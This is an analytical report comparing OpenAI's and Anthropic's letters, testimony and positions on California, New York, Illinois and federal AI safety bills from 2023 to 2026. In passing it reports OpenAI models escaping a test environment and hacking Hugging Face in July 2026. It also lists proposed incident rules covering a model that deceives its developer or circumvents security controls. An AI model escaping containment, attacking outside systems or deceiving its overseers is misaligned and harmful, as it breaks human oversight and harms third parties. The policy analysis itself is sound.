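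The 2025 letters borrowed some of their language from the White House. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reported that common themes matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position. By Tech Brew's count, OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages.

Critics who discount these letters as flattery should discount the 2023 letters for the same reason. When NTIA asked how to make AI accountable, OpenAI replied that it supported accountability. Its support for licences is more informative, because it could have satisfied NTIA by describing only its own tests, which took up most of the letter.

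All five companies were responding to the same request in 2025, so the request can't account for the differences between their letters. It complained about burdensome requirements, which gave companies an opening to criticize state laws, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did so. Anthropic didn't ask for federal preemption of state laws. That doesn't show that it supported those laws, but it suggests that the other three companies chose to ask for preemption and weren't just following the request's wording. Anthropic's support for the AI Safety Institute is also hard to explain as an attempt to please the administration, given what Vance had said about safety.

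The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, responded to the White House on March 14, one day after the date on OpenAI's letter. It introduced itself as developing ways to manage "the most significant national security and public safety risks" of frontier AI. This framing is unsurprising from a group that exists to work on safety, but it suggests that the companies thought the White House would tolerate it, and that some left it to the Forum while they argued about competition and state laws themselves.

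The companies' statements after the White House published its plan in July 2025 are a little more revealing. OpenAI (2025), in an October letter to the White House, welcomed the plan's recognition that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. OpenAI was again replying to a request from the same administration, so its consistency is weak evidence of conviction. Anthropic commented on its own website, without being asked. It welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing, and noted that many recommendations reflected its March letter. It still wanted strict export controls and standards requiring developers to be more open, and presented both as ways to secure American leadership.

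## Company letters and testimony on state AI bills

State bills, unlike the federal requests for comment, list the duties that a company would have to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken positions on the same bills at about the same time, so readers can compare how the two companies respond to the same proposed rules.

Three bills on frontier models are similar enough to compare provision by provision. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. None of the three required approval before a model's release.

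| | SB 1047, as amended in August 2024 | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that cost more than $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Required and public |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
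| Outside audit | Every year | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Enforcement | Court orders even before any harm; a poor plan could count against the developer in a lawsuit | Fines | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it in 2025, asked for a stronger version in 2026 | Supported |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Supported |

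### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, designed SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that the bill would add legal obligations and enforcement.

In a July 2024 letter to an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature adopted all of its amendments. The amendments would have dropped plans for a state office to write safety guidance, stopped the state from suing over the content of a safety plan before any harm had occurred, and given companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Companies would still have had to publish a safety plan and be truthful about it, and a developer whose poor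 plan contributed to a catastrophe would have shared the liability.

Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered.

Anthropic proposed detailed changes, but the amended bill might not have been as strong as the original. It relied on the fear of lawsuits, which is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt the developer anyway.

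The legislature adopted many of the amendments. On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024), and Amodei did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign it. He said the burden was feasible for companies like his, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away and that Congress would probably not act in time.

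OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day, with a copy to Newsom, opposing SB 1047 but supporting its aim of safe development. The company argued that federal agencies have the expertise to handle biological or nuclear risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

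Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons. But it asked for no amendment, and its objection would have applied to any state law on frontier safety. OpenAI said it supported three federal bills, which would have backed a government testing institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these bills would have imposed a duty on the company.

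Both companies were based in San Francisco, sold access to closed frontier models and would have had to obey the law. They wrote about the same text on the same day, so neither the bill's strictness nor the forum can explain why they disagreed. They may have judged the danger differently. Anthropic also markets itself as the safety-focused company, so outright opposition would have hurt it more.

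OpenAI sent its letter while Biden was still president, to Democrats in a state that Democrats run, which counts against the explanation that companies simply adapt to whoever governs. OpenAI had used a safety framing five months earlier in its comment on open models, when it faced no draft rule, whereas SB 1047 was close to passing. The difference in framing is some evidence that a binding bill can bring out the competitiveness framing without a change of administration, though it comes from only two documents on different subjects.

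OpenAI was open to some state AI laws. That same summer it backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content (Tong, Reuters, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*). In its letter to Wiener, it likewise invited states to legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

SB 1047 had supporters inside the AI industry and opponents outside it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, supported the bill, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed it in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's letter and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it. Former OpenAI researchers wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders two days after OpenAI did. Their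 *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warned that AI companies might build systems that could help create biological weapons.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI had not made that argument in its letter.

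### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. His office presented it as a way to write the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. It required no outside audit and gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had requested a year earlier.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on September 8, 2025, before the legislature had passed it. It preferred a federal law but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic (2025) also used competition as an argument for regulation, saying that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. It argued that requiring all of them to disclose would let them compete without making those cuts.

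Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the clearest case against the claim that companies oppose every particular rule, because the bill was specific, binding and likely to pass. But by Anthropic's own account, it would have to change little, since the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did. A year earlier, Anthropic had told Newsom that disclosure alone could let companies publish very weak plans and that harder incentives such as liability seemed important, but it endorsed SB 53 without them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

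OpenAI's main public contribution was a letter to Newsom that never mentioned SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. He had just announced that OpenAI intended to sign the code, and the company was already committed to working with the federal testing centre. OpenAI would therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

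Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, which is reasonable if the European code covers the same ground. But a company could have chosen the federal agreement instead, and those agreements were voluntary. The rest of the letter relied on a competitiveness framing. Lehane warned that Chinese companies would benefit from inconsistent American rules and asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had slowed California's aerospace industry.

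A letter that names no bill is also hard to use later as evidence that its author opposed a particular one. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025, and *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) named OpenAI and Meta as opponents of the bill in the lobbying battle that ended with its signing.

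### New York and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in late 2025 and resembles SB 53. The version the legislature first passed required audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit rule "was quietly stripped" after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York still required a single audit when a developer first came under the law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found no audit requirement. The latter is probably more reliable because it is a law firm's comparison of the statutes. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. Published letters can't show which companies wanted the audits removed,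 because the companies bargained in private.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, led the public opposition to Connecticut's SB 5, a broad 2026 AI law. It opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, citing the risk of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Coding the CCIA's letter as any one company's framing would be a mistake, because the association speaks for members who may disagree.

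### Illinois

Illinois was the first state where OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed rival bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would also have met the publication requirement automatically by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or reaching an agreement with a federal agency, the two routes Lehane had asked Newsom to accept.

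Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with lawmakers on AI liability, calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It hoped that such state laws would lead to a national framework that kept the United States ahead.

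By then, both companies had proposed tying a developer's liability to its safety plan. Anthropic's 2024 amendments would have made a developer with a bad plan more likely to be held liable for a catastrophe, while SB 3444 would have protected a developer that published a plan. Munis found no measure in SB 3444 to enforce the plan.

Anthropic would have had the same protection as OpenAI, so it was arguing against its own immediate financial interest. This is a weaker signal than it looks, because the experts Munis interviewed thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee in May.

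Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The bill would have exposed Anthropic to new liability, but it would probably have cost OpenAI more, because OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

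*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that Senator Bill Cunningham, who had filed SB 3444, chaired the April hearings where Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented SB 3261. Also in April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Edly-Allen later switched to SB 315, a compromise without the child protection rules, after negotiations that produced what she called "recommendations and red lines". *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and that Anthropic had also backed HB 4705, a House bill that kept the child protection rules.

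Trade associations opposed the audit requirement in SB 315. A witness for TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice (2026), an association whose members have included Google and Meta, testified in writing that nobody had established a method for auditing frontier safety or certified anyone to do it. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, Capitol News Illinois reported, and the House passed it unanimously.

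OpenAI thus supported SB 315, which has annual audits and a 72-hour deadline, two years after it opposed SB 1047, which had both. But SB 315's audits are weaker. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, said an auditor will check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company could pass and still release something dangerous. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether developers were taking "reasonable care" to avoid harm.

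That difference could explain why OpenAI preferred SB 315, but OpenAI hadn't complained about audits or reasonable care in 2024. Its stated objection to SB 1047 was to states regulating frontier models at all, which applies equally to SB 315. OpenAI said it was supporting state efforts in the absence of federal action, but there was no federal law in 2024 either. By 2026, though, California and New York had already legislated, so OpenAI could no longer prevent state rules but could still influence the next one.

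Anthropic also compromised, accepting in Illinois the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that it had criticized as too short in 2024.

### OpenAI's endorsements in California in 2026

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company wanted the law to require both monitoring of new models during development and stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI said its own version of these safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

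Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI but might also be necessary. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so they would not keep out startups unless the state lowered that threshold. More immediately, OpenAI's large rivals would have to pay for precautions that OpenAI had already taken.

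On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before and was reconsidering "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Two of the bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system for approving and registering AI auditors. Newsom signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsement is unlikely to have influenced him. The other two were AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and SB 1119, on companion chatbots for children. OpenAI had written to Newsom in support of SB 1119 twelve days earlier (OpenAI, 2026).

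The dates only partly fit the explanation that new evidence changed OpenAI's mind. The company was already supporting state rules in Illinois in the spring, before its models attacked Hugging Face, although earlier advances may have contributed. Its framing changed less than its position. Lehane still wrote about American leadership, but he now argued that it depends on safeguards, because people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Brad Smith of Microsoft had made much the same argument to the Senate in 2025 while warning against state preapproval, whereas Lehane used it to support mandatory federal rules.

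The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because national and international standards were still developing. NetChoice had opposed the Illinois audits because there were no certified auditors. Together, these positions would delay both the audits and what is needed to make them work. But the two associations have different members and may never have coordinated.

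### The argument over differing state laws

The companies' argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger than the slogan suggests. A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily train separate versions for California and Illinois. The strictest state therefore tends to set the rules for the whole country, though voters elsewhere have no say in them. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states with frontier laws have about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market, and presented this combined share as a way to set a national standard.

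The laws also set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, while California may allow 15 days. A company's lawyers have to work out which definitions apply while its engineers are trying to contain the damage. Anthropic raised a related concern in 2024, arguing that a very short deadline was more likely to distract the people responding than to help them.

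Testing whether a model could help make a weapon requires classified information that states don't have, so a state agency might approve a dangerous model or penalize a harmless one. Each additional set of rules also has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies and which American developers can't avoid as easily as Chinese ones. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also argued that many state bills risk exceeding the constitutional limits on states' power to regulate interstate commerce.

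The industry's numbers for this argument are less convincing. OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork arising from the 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is tax revenue that its economist, using the association's own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

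Most of those bills have little to do with frontier safety. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) counted 48 AI bills in California that year, and found laws or proposals about sexual deepfakes in all 50 states. OpenAI had told Wiener that the states should handle deepfakes, among other subjects. By July 2026, the patchwork on frontier safety consisted of three state laws, two of them modelled on California's.

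States reply that they would not need to legislate if Congress did. At the signing of SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Anthropic had made the same argument for SB 53. The Senate also declined to block state AI laws, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on them from a budget bill.

Federal inaction weakens the case for waiting, though it doesn't make a particular state law a good one or give Illinois access to classified information. A company that objects to a patchwork of state laws should accept a single national rule of the same strength, so the federal law it would support is better evidence of its sincerity than its complaints about the states. Lehane has since adopted part of the states' position with what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states would converge on common safeguards that Congress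 could later make national.

### How far state records allow a count

Illinois's legislative records are fairly open. Anyone can file a witness slip on a bill, with or without an account, or submit written testimony, and the legislature broadcasts its hearings (Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details*). A researcher could therefore list the companies that registered on each bill, but the total number of slips would mostly measure how well each side had mobilized its supporters.

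The decisive exchanges often happened outside public letters and testimony. Moore described months of closed negotiations over SB 315, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in the state capital. A sample of letters also overrepresents positions that companies were willing to publish. OpenAI, for example, put its 2025 letter to Newsom on its own website.

Researchers can still count companies' positions on selected bills, as long as they treat the count as describing only those bills. Among SB 1047, SB 53, SB 3444 and SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed only on SB 315.

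### Rules in general and rules in particular

From August 2024 to August 2025, OpenAI praised federal regulation but opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. This fits well with the claim that companies favour regulation in general but oppose each actual rule, at least on frontier safety. The claim fits the trade associations best, but it doesn't describe OpenAI in 2026 or Anthropic, which negotiated over SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53.

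How strict a bill is matters to Anthropic and OpenAI, but the kind of requirements it sets seems to matter more. Both companies eventually accepted fines, short deadlines and annual audits. Most of the laws they supported let developers write their own safety plans and required them to follow those plans. The companies were warier of letting a state judge whether a plan was good enough, which was Anthropic's main complaint about SB 1047 in July 2024. Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to accept liability when things went wrong.

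The forum's effect on framing is harder to assess. The governors of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut were all Democrats, so these cases can't show what the companies would say to a Republican legislature. In its 2025 letters, OpenAI warned a Republican White House about China and state laws in March and gave a Democratic governor much the same warning in August. Its framing that year depended less on the audience's party than the usual account suggests.

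None of the three frontier laws lets a state reject a company's safety plan for being too weak. California may come closer to testing how companies respond when the state decides what the rules require. On September 18, 2026, after alarm over AI systems that had escaped control, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

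## Federal bills and the companies' own proposals for regulation

When OpenAI opposed state bills, it usually said it wanted one national rule instead. Members of Congress have since drafted several such rules, and the companies published their own plans in 2026. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, but readers can still compare each company's statements with the proposals available at that time.

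| Federal proposal | Effect on state laws | OpenAI's position at the time | Anthropic's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill, May to July 2025 | Bans state AI rules for ten years | Wanted preemption in return for voluntary testing | Opposed the moratorium, wanted a disclosure law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Preempts laws on developing models for three years | Wanted mandatory evaluation without a veto, then preemption | Wanted power to block releases, with preemption only by an equally strong law |
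| Senate talks, September 2026 | Preempts state AI laws, on terms still under negotiation | The talks' strongest supporter | Sceptical |
| Three bills, early December 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in place | Called for standards to keep people in control of AI | Wanted strong rules at home and tighter controls on China |

### Preemption without a federal rule

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the states' rules. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI had used a similar argument in March, when it asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws.

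Amodei opposed the moratorium. He wanted a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, and he suggested that states could pass narrow disclosure rules until a federal standard replaced them (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises the argument). So Anthropic could accept preemption if a federal standard took the place of state laws, but not if nothing did. Anthropic gave up little by supporting disclosure because it already published this kind of information. But the moratorium would have freed it from state AI laws for a decade, so a company that only wanted fewer rules would have supported it.

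After the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House proposed a different version in March 2026, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a single national standard. States would have kept their general laws and their control over where data centres go. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the administration argued that a patchwork of state laws would damage the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race". OpenAI and Google had made the same argument to the White House a year earlier.

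### The plans of June 2026

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test new models for up to 30 days before full release. Within about ten days, OpenAI, Anthropic and a bipartisan group in the House had each published a plan with mandatory rules.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposed that the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate the models and recommend precautions but was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted annual outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all modelled on the laws of California and New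 York and the Illinois bill. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI's public plan was stricter than the "purely voluntary" partnership it had proposed in 2025 and weaker than the licence Altman had suggested in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman met lawmakers in person that week, asked for more money for federal testing and urged them to reject any requirement for government approval. OpenAI's private lobbying therefore matched its public plan on the most contested point.

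The plan mostly used a safety framing, but it also combined safety with competitiveness. OpenAI asked for tighter export controls on chips and described American leadership in computing power as "a frontier safety strategy". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the plan also defined safety narrowly. It covered catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but left out privacy, fraud, discrimination and job losses, which cause most of the everyday compliance costs for a company selling a product. Khan thinks this choice is defensible, because the risks it covers are the ones that could be catastrophic, but also convenient for the companies.

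Khan's more practical objection is that Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress acted on preemption first, the state laws would disappear before the federal system worked. OpenAI did write that preemption should come with the framework "in place", so the danger is that Congress adopts only half the plan. Khan adds that the deadline makes the evaluation only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because an agency too short of staff to finish a test in time would have no control over the release.

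Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft Great American AI Act on June 4. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

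OpenAI's plan closely resembled the draft, since both would have moved the state frontier laws to the federal level and then limited the states. OpenAI published two days earlier, but that is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Obernolte and Trahan had negotiated for months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a company with lobbyists in Washington could easily have known the draft's outline.

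Anthropic's proposal came about a week after OpenAI's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A public agency or private bodies licensed and inspected by the government might run the tests.

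Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its full framework, proposes rules for developers that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train models and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic opposed letting any federal law weaker than its own proposal preempt state law. Even under a strong federal law, it wanted states to keep their powers over everything that law did not cover, and complying with federal rules would not protect a company from state lawsuits (Anthropic (2026)).

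Anthropic therefore asked for its own products to be subject to a veto and turned down the legal protections that usually make federal regulation attractive to companies. That is stronger evidence of sincerity than a call for disclosure. But it is still a proposal, and it went further than any bill then before Congress. A company can ask for a great deal at low risk if it expects lawmakers to settle for less.

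Amodei attributed the change to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right policy. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had already asked for mandatory tests in 2023 and softened the request in 2025. New evidence may explain why it returned to a strong request, but Amodei's other reason, that transparency was "all that was possible" politically, better explains why it softened the request.

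A day or two after the essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government was therefore already restricting models without a statute written for that purpose. Anthropic's plan would have limited such orders to the four risks and added safeguards against political favouritism. A company might want a law partly to protect itself from improvised orders, although Amodei published his essay before this order was issued.

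### A safety request that binds somebody else

Earlier in June, Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had signed an open letter to Congress about synthetic DNA and RNA. Laboratories order these materials from specialist suppliers, and the signatories feared that AI would help people with bad intentions learn what to order and how to use it. They asked Congress to make suppliers screen every order and keep records. In February, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to require screening.

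The letter used a pure safety framing and had support from dozens of experts in biology and national security. But the duty it proposed would fall on DNA suppliers, and the AI companies would pay nothing, so the letter is very weak evidence of their attitude to regulating AI. The best evidence that the rule made sense is that two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. They may have had a commercial motive, since suppliers that already screen voluntarily would like their competitors to bear the same cost.

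### How far the chief executives agreed

In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* argued that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now wanted "remarkably similar" rules. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models and favoured American leadership in setting the standards, but they disagreed about who should be able to stop a release.

| Proposal | Model for it | Who tests or certifies | Who could stop a release |
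|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June | None named | CAISI and auditors it certifies | Nobody but the developer |
| Amodei, June | The FAA | A public agency or licensed private evaluators | The government |
| Hassabis, July | FINRA, which American brokers fund and a federal agency oversees | An industry-funded standards body | Nobody at first; reviews could later become a condition of selling the model |
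| Altman, in the *Financial Times*, early summer | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | The forum, by withholding access to models and markets |

Altman's two proposals are hard to reconcile. His international forum could cut off companies and countries that failed to meet its standards, while OpenAI's domestic plan gave the US government no power to block a release. He might answer that certification puts pressure on a company without requiring its government's permission. But the forum was also the more distant prospect, and it is easier to agree to a strong body that doesn't exist yet than to one that might open next year.

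Axios reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block releases from its first day, but Anthropic also wrote that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and tighten it later. In that respect, his plan is closer to Hassabis's than the comparison of the FAA with FINRA suggests.

### From the FRONTIER Act to the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. These incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill went to committee the same day (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

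The sponsors combined the safety and competitiveness framings. Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited the model that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week" and said the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Companies that spoke this way in 2026 may simply have been using language that lawmakers of both parties already used.

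Trahan's office then published *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of praise for the bill from think tanks and advocacy groups. It said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption, though one of the groups still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. It quotes no frontier developer. The companies may have been holding back, or Trahan, a Democrat who had been criticized over preemption, may have preferred not to advertise their support.

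By September, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Under the bill, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

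When Cruz questioned Altman in 2025, he called prior approval "heavy handed." Sixteen months later he was negotiating over a power to stop releases, so attitudes had changed among lawmakers as well as companies.

On September 9, with the talks under way, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The proposed rules included testing by independent assessors, mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, written notice when a model circumvents security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that a well-resourced laboratory already does all of this, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The word "gates" also suggests that a failed evaluation could block deployment, which would go beyond OpenAI's June plan.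 But the government would gain no veto if the developer ran the evaluation and decided whether its own model had passed.

OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they feared that the bill would let the industry regulate itself (Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). This fits the companies' June plans, since the Senate bill offered the broad preemption that OpenAI wanted and that Anthropic would accept only in return for strong rules. But OpenAI's support was also somewhat surprising, because the draft reportedly included the blocking power it had opposed. It may have changed its mind, or expected the power to be weakened before a vote.

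On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). There was still no sign of a bill in early December. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship and much of his power to restart the talks on his terms.

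By December 4, other lawmakers had put forward three serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast the companies increased their models' capabilities, although most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

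### Why the safety language returned

The companies' safety language clearly became stronger between 2025 and late 2026. This may have been because binding rules had become more likely, because the companies were being offered preemption of state laws, or because alarming events had occurred. The timing partly fits each explanation.

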